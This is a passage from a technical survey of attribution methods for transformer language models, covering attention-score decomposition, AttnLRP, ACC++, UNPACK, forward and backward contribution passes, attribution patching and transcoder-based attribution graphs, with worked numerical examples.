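On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the final "Aunt" have high attention scores because they respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads bring the information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, and their scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for a title before a name on the key side.

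Kamath and colleagues tested the first part by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their keys. Haiku then stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts, but they had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

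In the multiple-choice case, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias always contributes to this attention, which is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthening them on another option changed Haiku's answer. The explanation is incomplete because error terms hide much of what produces these features on 1945.

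A third example shows that which heads carry the features can matter more than the features themselves. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly generic features on "banana" contribute to the answer, but different heads carry them. A pair such as yellow and banana raises the attention score in one set of heads and lowers it in the other, while red and banana does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

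These interventions are good evidence that the largest pairs matter on the chosen prompts. However, a list of pairs explains only one token's score, and a head's attention to that token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. For example, a term that adds 3 to every position's score doesn't change the pattern. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms for all positions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

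*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reduces the number of terms by splitting the query into its parts in a few low-dimensional subspaces, such as one for the order of items and one for their wording, and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, the contributions of these parts and the remainder still add up to the score. The remainder's contribution is the part of the score that the chosen subspaces don't explain.

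Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Compared with ordinary GPT-2, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. This helps only if the analyst can study the retrained model instead of the original.

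### How a score changes the head's output

To continue from the scores to the logits, we need to know how a change in one score changes what the head writes. Fix the query position, and let the head's output be $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Raising the score $s_k$ raises the weight $a_k$ and lowers all the others, because the weights must sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$$

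where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k v_k - a_k\sum_j a_j v_j = a_k\,(v_k - o)$$

The derivative of a head's output with respect to a position's attention score is the attention weight times the difference between that position's value and the head's attention-weighted average value. Attending more to a position therefore changes nothing if its value equals the average. The derivatives for all positions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect, as it should.

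Take the head from the earlier example, with scores of 2.2 and 0, weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, values of 2 and 0, and an output of 1.8. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.9 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.18. Multiplying by the score of 2.2 predicts a fall of 0.40 if we set that score to zero. The real fall is 0.80. With other scores the error can be much larger, in either direction:

| Scores | Real fall when the first becomes zero | Predicted fall |
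|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 6 and 6 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When a head attends almost entirely to one token, small changes in the score barely affect its output, so the prediction is close to zero. This is a problem because analysts often want to explain heads with such concentrated attention.

Achtibat and colleagues use this derivative in AttnLRP because the standard rules of layer-wise relevance propagation don't suit the softmax. They expand the softmax as a first-order Taylor series around the recorded scores and apply the half rule twice, first between weights and values and then between queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues' Layer-wise Target Propagation uses the same expansion but makes the shares adjustable. By default, the value path gets half and the query and key paths get a quarter each, as in AttnLRP.

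These credits don't add up to the head's output. In the example, the value path gets 0.90 of the 1.80, and the query and key paths get 0.10 each. The other 0.70 goes to the constant term of the Taylor series, which belongs to no component. Leaving 0.50 of this unassigned is reasonable. If both scores were zero, the head would still attend equally to both positions and output 1, so no score is responsible for that output, and half of that output falls on the weights' side of the split. The remaining 0.20 is the error from using the slope at a single point.

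You et al. identify the same two problems, which they call structural bias and linearisation error. They still describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving credit locally, but this is true of the softmax step only if we count the constant term.

Jantsch and colleagues measured how much credit was lost on 200 factual prompts. The constant terms absorbed about 2.3% of the credit per layer, which they describe as a small proportion. But at the input, the total credit differed from the logit by 0.73 times the logit on average, about what 2.3% in each of 32 layers would add up to. For gradient times input, the gap was 1.01 times the logit, as we would expect from credits that sum to nearly zero. Layer-wise Target Propagation is closer to complete, but it still leaves most of the logit unaccounted for.

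Including the attention pattern in this way can also make the credits worse at predicting the effect of removing a token. You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a version that freezes the attention weights, on BERT models that classify sentiment. They removed one token at a time and correlated the resulting changes in output with the credits. On short texts, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. The attention pattern may still have mattered in those layers, since a poor linear estimate of its effect can be worse than no estimate.

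### Removing signals until the head stops attending

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid the single-point slope. Their method, ACC++, starts with an exact split of the scores among upstream components. It writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of singular directions,

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads on the query side and $v_k$ is its partner on the key side. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, whose queries have width 64, the 118 pieces give 7,552 candidates on the query side.

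Each candidate contributes to the score of every position the head can attend to, and the contributions of all candidates sum exactly to the head's row of scores. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, which accounts for competition between positions. It then removes the top candidates one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates form the explanation.

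An earlier version, ACC, replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and chose components and directions separately. Changing both shrank the average graph for IOI from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Many of the edges ACC included were therefore unnecessary for moving the attention weight below the threshold.

ACC++ also credits the S-Inhibition Heads. In a sentence where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone, four heads write a signal onto "Kelly", automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a matching signal onto "to", and Name Mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the same Name Mover relies on different signals.

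The labels are less certain than the signals, because a language model both writes and judges the labels. Franco and colleagues found that 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small met their statistical criterion for interpretability, but only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B did. The threshold is a heuristic, and the tracing stops at MLPs without explaining why an MLP wrote a signal. The removals test only whether one head would still attend to a token, not whether the model's answer would change. Franco and colleagues checked this separately on IOI and found that ablating the signals often measurably affected performance.

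### UNPACK's three branches

UNPACK, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traces a logit back to the input tokens in a single procedure. It begins with direct logit attribution. When some credit reaches a head, UNPACK first divides it among the positions the head read from, according to how much each one contributed to the output. It then divides each position's credit equally among three branches:

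- The key branch goes to the components at that position that contributed to the score.
- The query branch goes to the components at the head's own position that contributed to the score.
- The value branch goes to the components at the position read from that built the value vector.

The procedure repeats for each of these components until all paths end at embeddings. It doesn't use the derivative of the softmax. Within the query and key branches, each component gets credit in proportion to its contribution to the raw score.

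Chen and colleagues tested the token credits on GPT-2 small with 300 sentences of ordinary text. They set the tokens' embeddings to zero one after another and tracked the probability of the model's original prediction. On all 300 sentences, removing the tokens with the most credit first hurt the prediction more than removing those with the least credit first. A random ranking gave the same result on 49% of the sentences, and AttnLRP did on 99%. But CP-LRP reached 91% with frozen attention, so a method can do well on this test without explaining the attention pattern.

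A better test is whether UNPACK finds the S-Inhibition Heads. On 100 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the Name Movers and ranked the heads that feed them, excluding layer 0. S-Inhibition Heads appeared in the query branch every time, with a median rank of 1, and in the key branch in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found by patching.

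Layer-0 heads often outranked them, whether or not the prompt repeated a name, so Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias. This may be because UNPACK divides the raw attention score. A component that adds the same amount to every position's score gets credit for it, even though the softmax cancels its effect.

They also looked for signs of suppression at the second "John". They attributed the logit difference in favour of "John", the wrong answer, and compared the result with prompts that have three different names, where a third name replaces the second "John" and nothing suppresses it. The figures are percentages of the total positive credit.

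| Method | Third name, towards itself | Third name, towards another name | Second "John", towards "John" | Share of copying removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen attention) | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

The last column shows how far the repetition lowers the credit from the first column's level towards the second's. UNPACK has the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues note that there is no correct value to compare it with. The drop is large even with frozen attention, perhaps because the recorded patterns already reflect the suppression, so the model copies less from "John". Negative credit would be a clearer sign that the second "John" suppresses the prediction of "John". UNPACK gives no negative credit in GPT-2 small, but it does in three of the five Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tested.

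### The floor of 0.8

UNPACK often has to divide credit in proportion to contributions that nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2, their exact shares are 300% and −200%, and such shares multiply from layer to layer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues set a minimum for the size of the denominator:

$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k r_k\Big|,\; 0.8\sum_k |r_k|\Big)$$

where $r_k$ are the contributions. In the example the denominator becomes 4 instead of 1, and the shares become 75% and −50%. They add up to 25%, so three-quarters of the credit disappears. UNPACK therefore conserves credit only where the contributions mostly agree in sign.

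Chen and colleagues chose the floor of 0.8 by hand and repeated the token-removal test with other values on 15 short texts. With no floor, UNPACK conserves credit exactly but passed on only 53% of the texts, close to chance. With any floor from 0.2 to 2.0, it passed on all of them. The exact value makes little difference to this test, but the test uses only the tokens' ranking and can't detect missing credit. At a floor of 2.0, every division loses at least half of the credit.

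The equal division into thirds is another choice that the network doesn't determine. In the two-position example, suppose one component supplies the whole query side of the first score. The table shows that component's credit when the score is 2.2 and when it is 0.1, at which point the head attends almost equally to both positions. QK attributions are in units of score, while ACC++ attributions are in units of attention weight and are integrated from a score of zero.

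| Method | What the terms add up to | Score 2.2 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | The head's output | 0 | 0 |
| QK attributions | The score | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| AttnLRP, Layer-wise Target Propagation | The output only with an unassigned constant | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| ACC++ | The row of scores, before ranking | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| UNPACK | The output, except where the floor applies | 0.60 | 0.35 |
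| Real fall in output on removal | – | 0.80 | 0.05 |

UNPACK comes closest to the real effect at 2.2. At 0.1, however, it credits the component with seven times its real effect, because it always assigns a third of the credit to the query branch, even when the query hardly changes where the head attends.

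## Computing the contributions with a forward or a backward pass

With every nonlinear quantity frozen, the target is a product of the embeddings, the layers' matrices, and the unembedding vector of the target token. We can multiply this out from either end. A forward method starts at the embeddings and carries each piece of the stream through the layers separately. A backward method starts at the unembedding vector and computes how strongly the target depends on the stream at each earlier point.

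Both passes give the same result in the earlier network, which has one number in its stream and layers that multiply what they read by 0.5 and −0.4. In the forward pass, an input of 1 becomes 1.5 after layer 1 and 0.9 after layer 2. In the backward pass, each unit in the stream after layer 2 adds 1 to the output, each unit between the layers adds 0.6, and each unit before layer 1 adds 0.9. The input is 1, so its contribution is again 0.9.

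### Carrying the pieces forward

The forward algorithm keeps $M$ labelled vectors at every position, one for each piece, and they always add up to the residual stream at that position. If the pieces are tokens, piece $m$ starts as the whole embedding at position $m$ and as zero everywhere else.

```
run the model once; record sigma, the attention weights a and the MLP multipliers r
P[i,m] = embedding of token i if m = i, else 0
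for each layer, from first to last:
    N[i,m] = P[i,m] * G / sigma[i]
    P[i,m] = P[i,m] + sum over heads and j <= i of  a[i,j] * N[j,m] @ W_V @ W_O
    N[i,m] = P[i,m] * G / sigma[i]              # the MLP's own G and sigma
    P[i,m] = P[i,m] + (r[i] * (N[i,m] @ W_in)) @ W_out
score[m] = (P[last,m] * G / sigma[last]) @ u    # the final G and sigma
```

Here `r` is the ratio of each neuron's output to its input, and `u` is the target's unembedding vector, or the difference between two unembedding vectors. Hong and colleagues use the same loop in DePass, except that softmax shares replace `r` in the MLP line. Read literally, their formula also gives shares to tokens after position $i$, because a piece equal to zero still gets a share. The model can't have used those tokens, so an implementation should mask them.

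The method grew out of work on BERT. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much one token contributes to another by the length of the value vector that attention moves, rather than by the attention weight alone. A year later they added the residual connection and the first of BERT's two normalisations per layer. In *GlobEnc* (2022), Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues added the second normalisation and combined the layers by rollout, which multiplies the layers' token-to-token contribution tables. They left out the MLP's own output because it isn't linear.

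On film reviews, GlobEnc's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient-based scores, compared with −0.11 for raw attention weights. With only the first normalisation included, the correlation was −0.21, so a more complete decomposition isn't always better if it still omits some parts. Gradient-based scores are a weak standard for comparison, though, because of how normalisation affects gradients.

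Rollout also ignores the direction of each contribution because it tracks only lengths. Suppose a word adds 1 to some coordinate at one position and −1 at another, and a later head averages the two. The word's contribution cancels, but rollout still records it as positive. In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues therefore stopped using rollout and carried the vectors themselves through every layer, including the MLPs and the final classifier. This also gave each word a signed score for each label. DePass extended the approach to decoder-only models and to contributions from heads, neurons and subspaces as well as tokens.

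ALTI-Logit, another method for decoder-only models, needs a second forward pass but doesn't trace credit back through the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. It gives each MLP output at the last position a separate term, so the tokens' scores alone don't add up to the logit.

A forward pass produces a vector for every piece at every position and depth, so one run can be used for many targets. Hong and colleagues used a forward pass to explain a sparse autoencoder feature for climate change in Llama-3.1-8B. The feature's activation at the word "change" was 15.7. The preceding word "climate" contributed 16.5, and some other words contributed negative amounts. Reading off another feature at the same layer would need only another dot product.

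### Pulling the target back

The backward algorithm needs only one vector $t_i$ per position. The dot product of $t_i$ with any vector in the stream at position $i$ is that vector's contribution to the target.

1. Run the model and record the same quantities as before.
2. At the last position, set $t$ to the unembedding vector multiplied by $G/\sigma$ of the final normalisation. Set it to zero at all other positions.
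3. Going from the last layer to the first, update $t$ through the MLP and then through attention:

$$t_i^{\text{mid}} = t_i + \frac{G}{\sigma_i}\,W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(r_i)\,W_{\text{out}}\,t_i$$

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = t_j^{\text{mid}} + \sum_{\text{heads}}\,\sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}\,\frac{G}{\sigma_j}\,W_V W_O\,t_i^{\text{mid}}$$

4. Score each component by the dot product of its output with $t$ at the point where it writes to the stream.

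Attention carries information from position $j$ to position $i$ in the forward pass, so the second formula carries the target from $i$ back to $j$. A head at the second "John" can therefore get credit for a prediction made at "to", whereas direct logit attribution gives it none. If we skip step 3 and use the starting vector for every component at the last position, we get direct logit attribution.

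Jantsch and colleagues follow this scheme in Layer-wise Target Propagation, but they send part of the target back through the gates, queries and keys instead of completely freezing the gates and attention weights. The backward steps use transposed matrices, although they describe these steps as linearised inverses. The algorithm therefore also works when a layer's matrix has no inverse.

The scores of components at different depths overlap. In the network with one number, layer 1 writes 0.5 at a point where each unit adds 0.6 to the output, so its score is 0.3. Layer 2 writes −0.6 and scores −0.6. Removing layer 1 therefore lowers the output by 0.3, and removing layer 2 raises it by 0.6. But the input's score of 0.9 already includes the paths through both layers, so adding all three scores gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. To get the full output, we have to add the contributions of all the pieces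 of the stream at a single depth. Between the layers, these pieces are the input and layer 1's output, which contribute 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9.

### When the two directions agree

The forward and backward algorithms give identical scores when every rule is linear in the pieces, meaning that the rule applies the same fixed matrix to each piece. The choice between them then depends only on how much computation each needs. The forward algorithm has to carry every piece but can score any number of targets in one pass, while the backward algorithm needs a new pass for each target, however many pieces there are. Golden's detached Jacobian is an extreme case because it treats every coordinate of the final vector as a target.

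DePass has no equivalent backward pass, because a piece's softmax share depends on all the other pieces. After a forward run, we could divide the part of a neuron's output assigned to each piece by that piece's contribution to the neuron's input, and use the result as a multiplier. But the multiplier would differ between pieces, so each piece would need its own backward pass.

A simple test for linearity is to merge two pieces and check whether the merged piece's score equals the sum of their separate scores. DePass fails this test, as its scores for the split surname showed. A backward pass would always give a word the sum of its tokens' scores.

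DecompX fails the same test because it divides biases among the words using absolute values, which is not linear. Its activation rule is linear, so a backward pass would reproduce its scores exactly if the biases were kept in a separate term.

### Backpropagation with stopped gradients

There is usually no need to write the backward formulas by hand. Backpropagation already pulls a target back through a network, by multiplying it by each layer's matrix of derivatives. In a frozen network, those derivatives are the frozen matrices. So it's enough to tell the software which quantities to treat as constants, for example with PyTorch's detach operation:

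```
def norm(x):  return x / rms(x).detach() * G
def head(x):  return attention_weights(x).detach() @ x @ W_V @ W_O
def mlp(x):   z = x @ W_in
              return (z * normal_cdf(z).detach()) @ W_out    # GELU

target = logits[last, "Mary"] - logits[last, "John"]
t      = gradient of target with respect to the embeddings
score  = sum of (embeddings * t) over the coordinates of each token
```

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, introduced this trick for attention weights and normalisation. They arrived at it through layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues had proposed in 2015 for image classifiers. LRP begins with the value of the output and calls it relevance. It then hands this relevance down layer by layer, with the requirement that each layer passes on as much as it receives. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the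 usual rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

so each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero.

This looks quite different from backpropagation, but it becomes the same thing if we keep track of relevance per unit of activation, $c_j = R_j/z_j$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the rule turns into

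$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad R_i = x_i\,c_i$$

and the first equation is how backpropagation passes a gradient through a linear layer. At an activation function $g$, LRP hands relevance down unchanged, so $c$ is multiplied by $g(z)/z$, which is the ratio rule again. The gradient form also avoids dividing by small values of $z_j$ in the linear layers.

Ali and colleagues showed that plain gradient times input is an LRP rule that doesn't conserve relevance at normalisations and in attention heads, for the reasons given earlier. Detaching the denominators and the attention weights fixes this, and slightly reduces the computation in the backward pass because there are fewer derivatives to calculate. Ali and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for all other layers. Apart from biases, this conserves relevance for ReLU but not for GELU, so later versions also detach part of the activation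 function.

Other implementations apply LRP's rules explicitly. The original code for AttnLRP replaced PyTorch's backward function for every type of layer, but *A Close Look* showed that a modified gradient times input is simpler and faster. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which walks backwards through the graph of operations that the software has already built and applies a rule at each operation. It doesn't require rewriting the model's code, so it is useful for unfamiliar architectures.

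*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the gradient form to another kind of data, using it to find which inputs drive a forecasting model's prediction. It averages the absolute values of the scores over many examples, which is reasonable for ranking inputs, but the averages no longer add up to the output.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

So far the scores answer how much a component contributed on one prompt. For comparison with activation patching, we want to estimate what happens if the component's activation changes from $n$ to $n'$, its value on a second prompt. With $L$ for the target, the exact effect and three estimates are:

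$$\text{Activation patching:}\quad L(n') - L(n)$$

$$\text{Attribution patching:}\quad (n'-n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n}$$

$$\text{RelP:}\quad (n'-n)\cdot\rho$$

$$\text{Integrated gradients:}\quad (n'-n)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n+\alpha(n'-n)}d\alpha$$

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, uses the ordinary gradient on the original prompt. In relevance patching (RelP), Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with $\rho$, the coefficient from an LRP backward pass. $\rho$ is the vector $t$ from the previous sections, taken at the component's output, so if $n'$ is zero, RelP's estimate is the negative of the component's contribution. For integrated gradients, the path now runs between the component's activations on the two prompts, and in practice the gradient is evaluated at a limited number of steps.

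The estimates differ for $L = n^2$ at $n = 1$, where the gradient is 2 and the frozen multiplier is 1.

| Change in $n$ | Real effect | Attribution patching | RelP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

As before, the frozen multiplier is exact for a full removal and the gradient is close for a small change, but a patch from a second prompt is usually neither a full removal nor a small change.

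The exactness of integrated gradients is less useful than it seems. If only one component moves, the integral always equals the patching effect, but computing it takes several forward and backward passes, while patching the component directly takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients saves time only if many components move together and share the same passes. The credits then add up to the joint effect of moving them all, but an individual credit need not match the effect of patching that component alone.

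The estimate also depends on the number of steps. With ten steps, each evaluated at its far end, the estimate for the change from 1 to 3 is 8.4 instead of 8. With 32 steps, it is 8.1.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients inside each layer of BERT-base, typically with 32 steps. It calculates contributions from the layer's input to each head's output, and from that output to the next layer's input, then multiplies them along each route. It compares the result with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once.

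For each output token, both sets of contributions are scaled to sum to one. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the closest combination was still an average distance of 0.77 away. Two sets with all their weight on different tokens would be 1.41 apart. Two attributions can both be complete and still disagree strongly. Suzuki and colleagues used only BERT-base, a small model by current standards, because of the computation required.

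### Running time and memory

The table shows how many passes each method needs after the original run to score $M$ pieces for one target. Jantsch and colleagues timed three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using short factual prompts and longer reading-comprehension prompts.

| Method | Further passes | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $M$ forward | 14.88 s | 5,371 s |
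| DePass | Forward, with all $M$ pieces in batches | 14.91 s | 5,452 s |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 1 backward | 4.98 s | 129 s |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 1 forward on the second prompt, 1 backward | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, $K$ steps | 1 forward on the second prompt, about $K$ forward and $K$ backward | – | – |

Layer-wise Target Propagation was three times as fast as the others on short prompts and over 40 times as fast on long ones. For Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, it was 41 to 63 times as fast on long prompts. If the pieces are tokens, a longer prompt has more of them and each pass also takes longer, which would explain why patching and DePass slow down so much. Jantsch and colleagues were timing their own method, but we would expect this difference from the number of passes.

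It's more surprising that Jantsch and colleagues found DePass no faster than patching. When Hong and colleagues attributed a prediction to the 11,008 neurons of one MLP layer in Llama-2-7B, DePass took 7.22 seconds and ablation took 321 seconds. Batching probably explains the difference. Carrying a piece through the network takes nearly as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass, so DePass saves time mainly by processing many pieces in parallel. Jantsch and colleagues gave all methods the same batch size, which would remove most of that advantage.

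Memory limits how many pieces DePass can process in parallel. For a 1,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the undivided stream takes about 8 MB in 16-bit precision. Splitting it at every position into 1,000 pieces, one per token, raises this to about 8 GB. The softmax shares inside an MLP layer would need more than three times that amount in addition, so DePass has to process the pieces in groups.

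A backward pass avoids this but has to store the activations from the forward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, Layer-wise Target Propagation had slightly higher peak memory than the other two methods, at 21.6 GB on the short prompts compared with 21.0 GB for patching. It also needs a new backward pass for each target, so explaining a 200-token answer token by token would take 200 backward passes.

### Checking that the terms add up

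Any implementation of a complete method should pass a simple numerical check. The modified model has to produce the same logits as the original, and the scores at the input have to add up to the target:

$$L = \sum_i x_i\cdot t_i + \sum_b b\cdot t_b$$

The second sum runs over all the biases, including LayerNorm's shifts, and $t_b$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the bias $b$ in the frozen network. Backpropagation can supply these gradients with little extra computation. *A Close Look* suggests instead setting every bias to zero for the test, so that the tokens' scores alone should add up to the logit.

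The check works on a model with random weights, so it can run on a tiny network in 64-bit arithmetic before anyone loads a large one. If the check fails, the size of the error often indicates the cause.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Sum close to zero on every prompt | The final normalisation's denominator isn't detached |
| Sum too large in a model with gated MLPs | The product of gate and up-projection isn't halved |
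| Sum correct only with the biases set to zero | The bias terms are missing |
| Component scores add up to the wrong total although the token scores are right | The components come from different depths and overlap |
| Error of about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic that shrinks in 32-bit | Rounding |

To find the faulty layer, we can compute the sum of $x_i\cdot t_i$ at every layer. In a model without biases, this sum should stay constant, so the first layer where it changes contains the mistake.

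Layer-wise Target Propagation can't pass the check in this form, because the constant terms in its expansion of the softmax take about 2.3% of the credit per layer. At the input, the gap averages 0.73 times the logit, so the tokens' scores typically add up to only about 27% of the logit.

The gap varies little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.042, as we would expect from a systematic leak. But with a leak this large, we could miss a programming error. A safer test is to calculate each constant term's credit from the expansion formula and add it back. The total should then match the logit.

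The individual terms can be wrong even when their total is correct. For example, the sum is still exact if a programmer means to use the half rule but freezes the gate by mistake. To catch such errors, we can remove one piece from the frozen network, keep all the recorded quantities fixed, and compare how much the target falls with that piece's score. If the gate product is also frozen as the half rule prescribes, the two should agree to within rounding. Comparing the results of the forward and backward algorithms on the same short prompt tests all the terms at once, provided the two implementations don't share the code for their rules.

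## Replacing MLP layers with sparse features

All the methods so far keep the model's own neurons and freeze something about each one. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so a full account of a single position has about 350,000 neuron terms. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so even a large term can be hard to interpret. The alternative is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and the active ones become the nodes of the explanation.

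### How a transcoder makes the MLP linear

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits this way on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

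Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes to the stream. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where the second term pushes most activations to zero. The contribution of feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same position is then

$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Apart from the normalisation between the layers, only the activation $a_i$ depends on the prompt. If an attention head carries the signal from one position to another, $d_i$ is first multiplied by the head's value and output matrices and by the frozen attention weight.

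Because the dot products are fixed, an analyst can study a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one early feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

With a transcoder, we no longer need the ratio rule for GELU or the half rule for SwiGLU, because both operations are inside the MLP that the transcoder replaces. An active ReLU feature has a slope of 1, so its activation is exactly the sum of its inputs plus its bias until a change switches it off. We now have to test whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP.

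Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the embeddings and attention outputs. In their graph, a target's value is the sum of contributions from the leaf nodes, which have no inputs. Contributions can be large and opposite in sign. For example, GPT-2 small has a feature for being inside square brackets that stays active after a nested pair closes. At that point, a feature for opening brackets contributed 314% of its activation, and a feature for closing brackets made a negative contribution.

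Ge and colleagues see an advantage in evaluating a circuit from this sum alone, because backup components can't interfere as they do after an ablation. However, the sum measures the circuit's completeness rather than its faithfulness.

### Features that write to many layers

With one transcoder per layer, near-copies of the same feature often appear in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers still use, because the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth and normalisation then shrinks older information.

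Their cross-layer transcoder lets a single feature do all of this amplifying. The feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x^{\ell}W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} a^{\ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. All the layers train together on the loss

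$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end.

Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that, on one H100 GPU, training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours, and training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

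### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a replacement model, in which errors can build up from layer to layer. To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues instead use a local replacement model. They freeze attention and normalisation as usual, and at every layer and position they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and its reconstruction. The local model then matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

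Each of these differences becomes an error node, which feeds other nodes but has no inputs of its own and no interpretation. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder's features never activated and the error nodes held every MLP output. In one graph, for a deliberately garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

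The explanation takes the form of an attribution graph, whose nodes are token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\,J_{\ell}\,e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source feature adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J_\ell$ is the sum of all linear paths from that layer and position to the target, along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads. No path goes through an MLP, because any effect through an MLP must pass through another feature. One backward pass from $e_t$, with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, gives all the edges into $t$.

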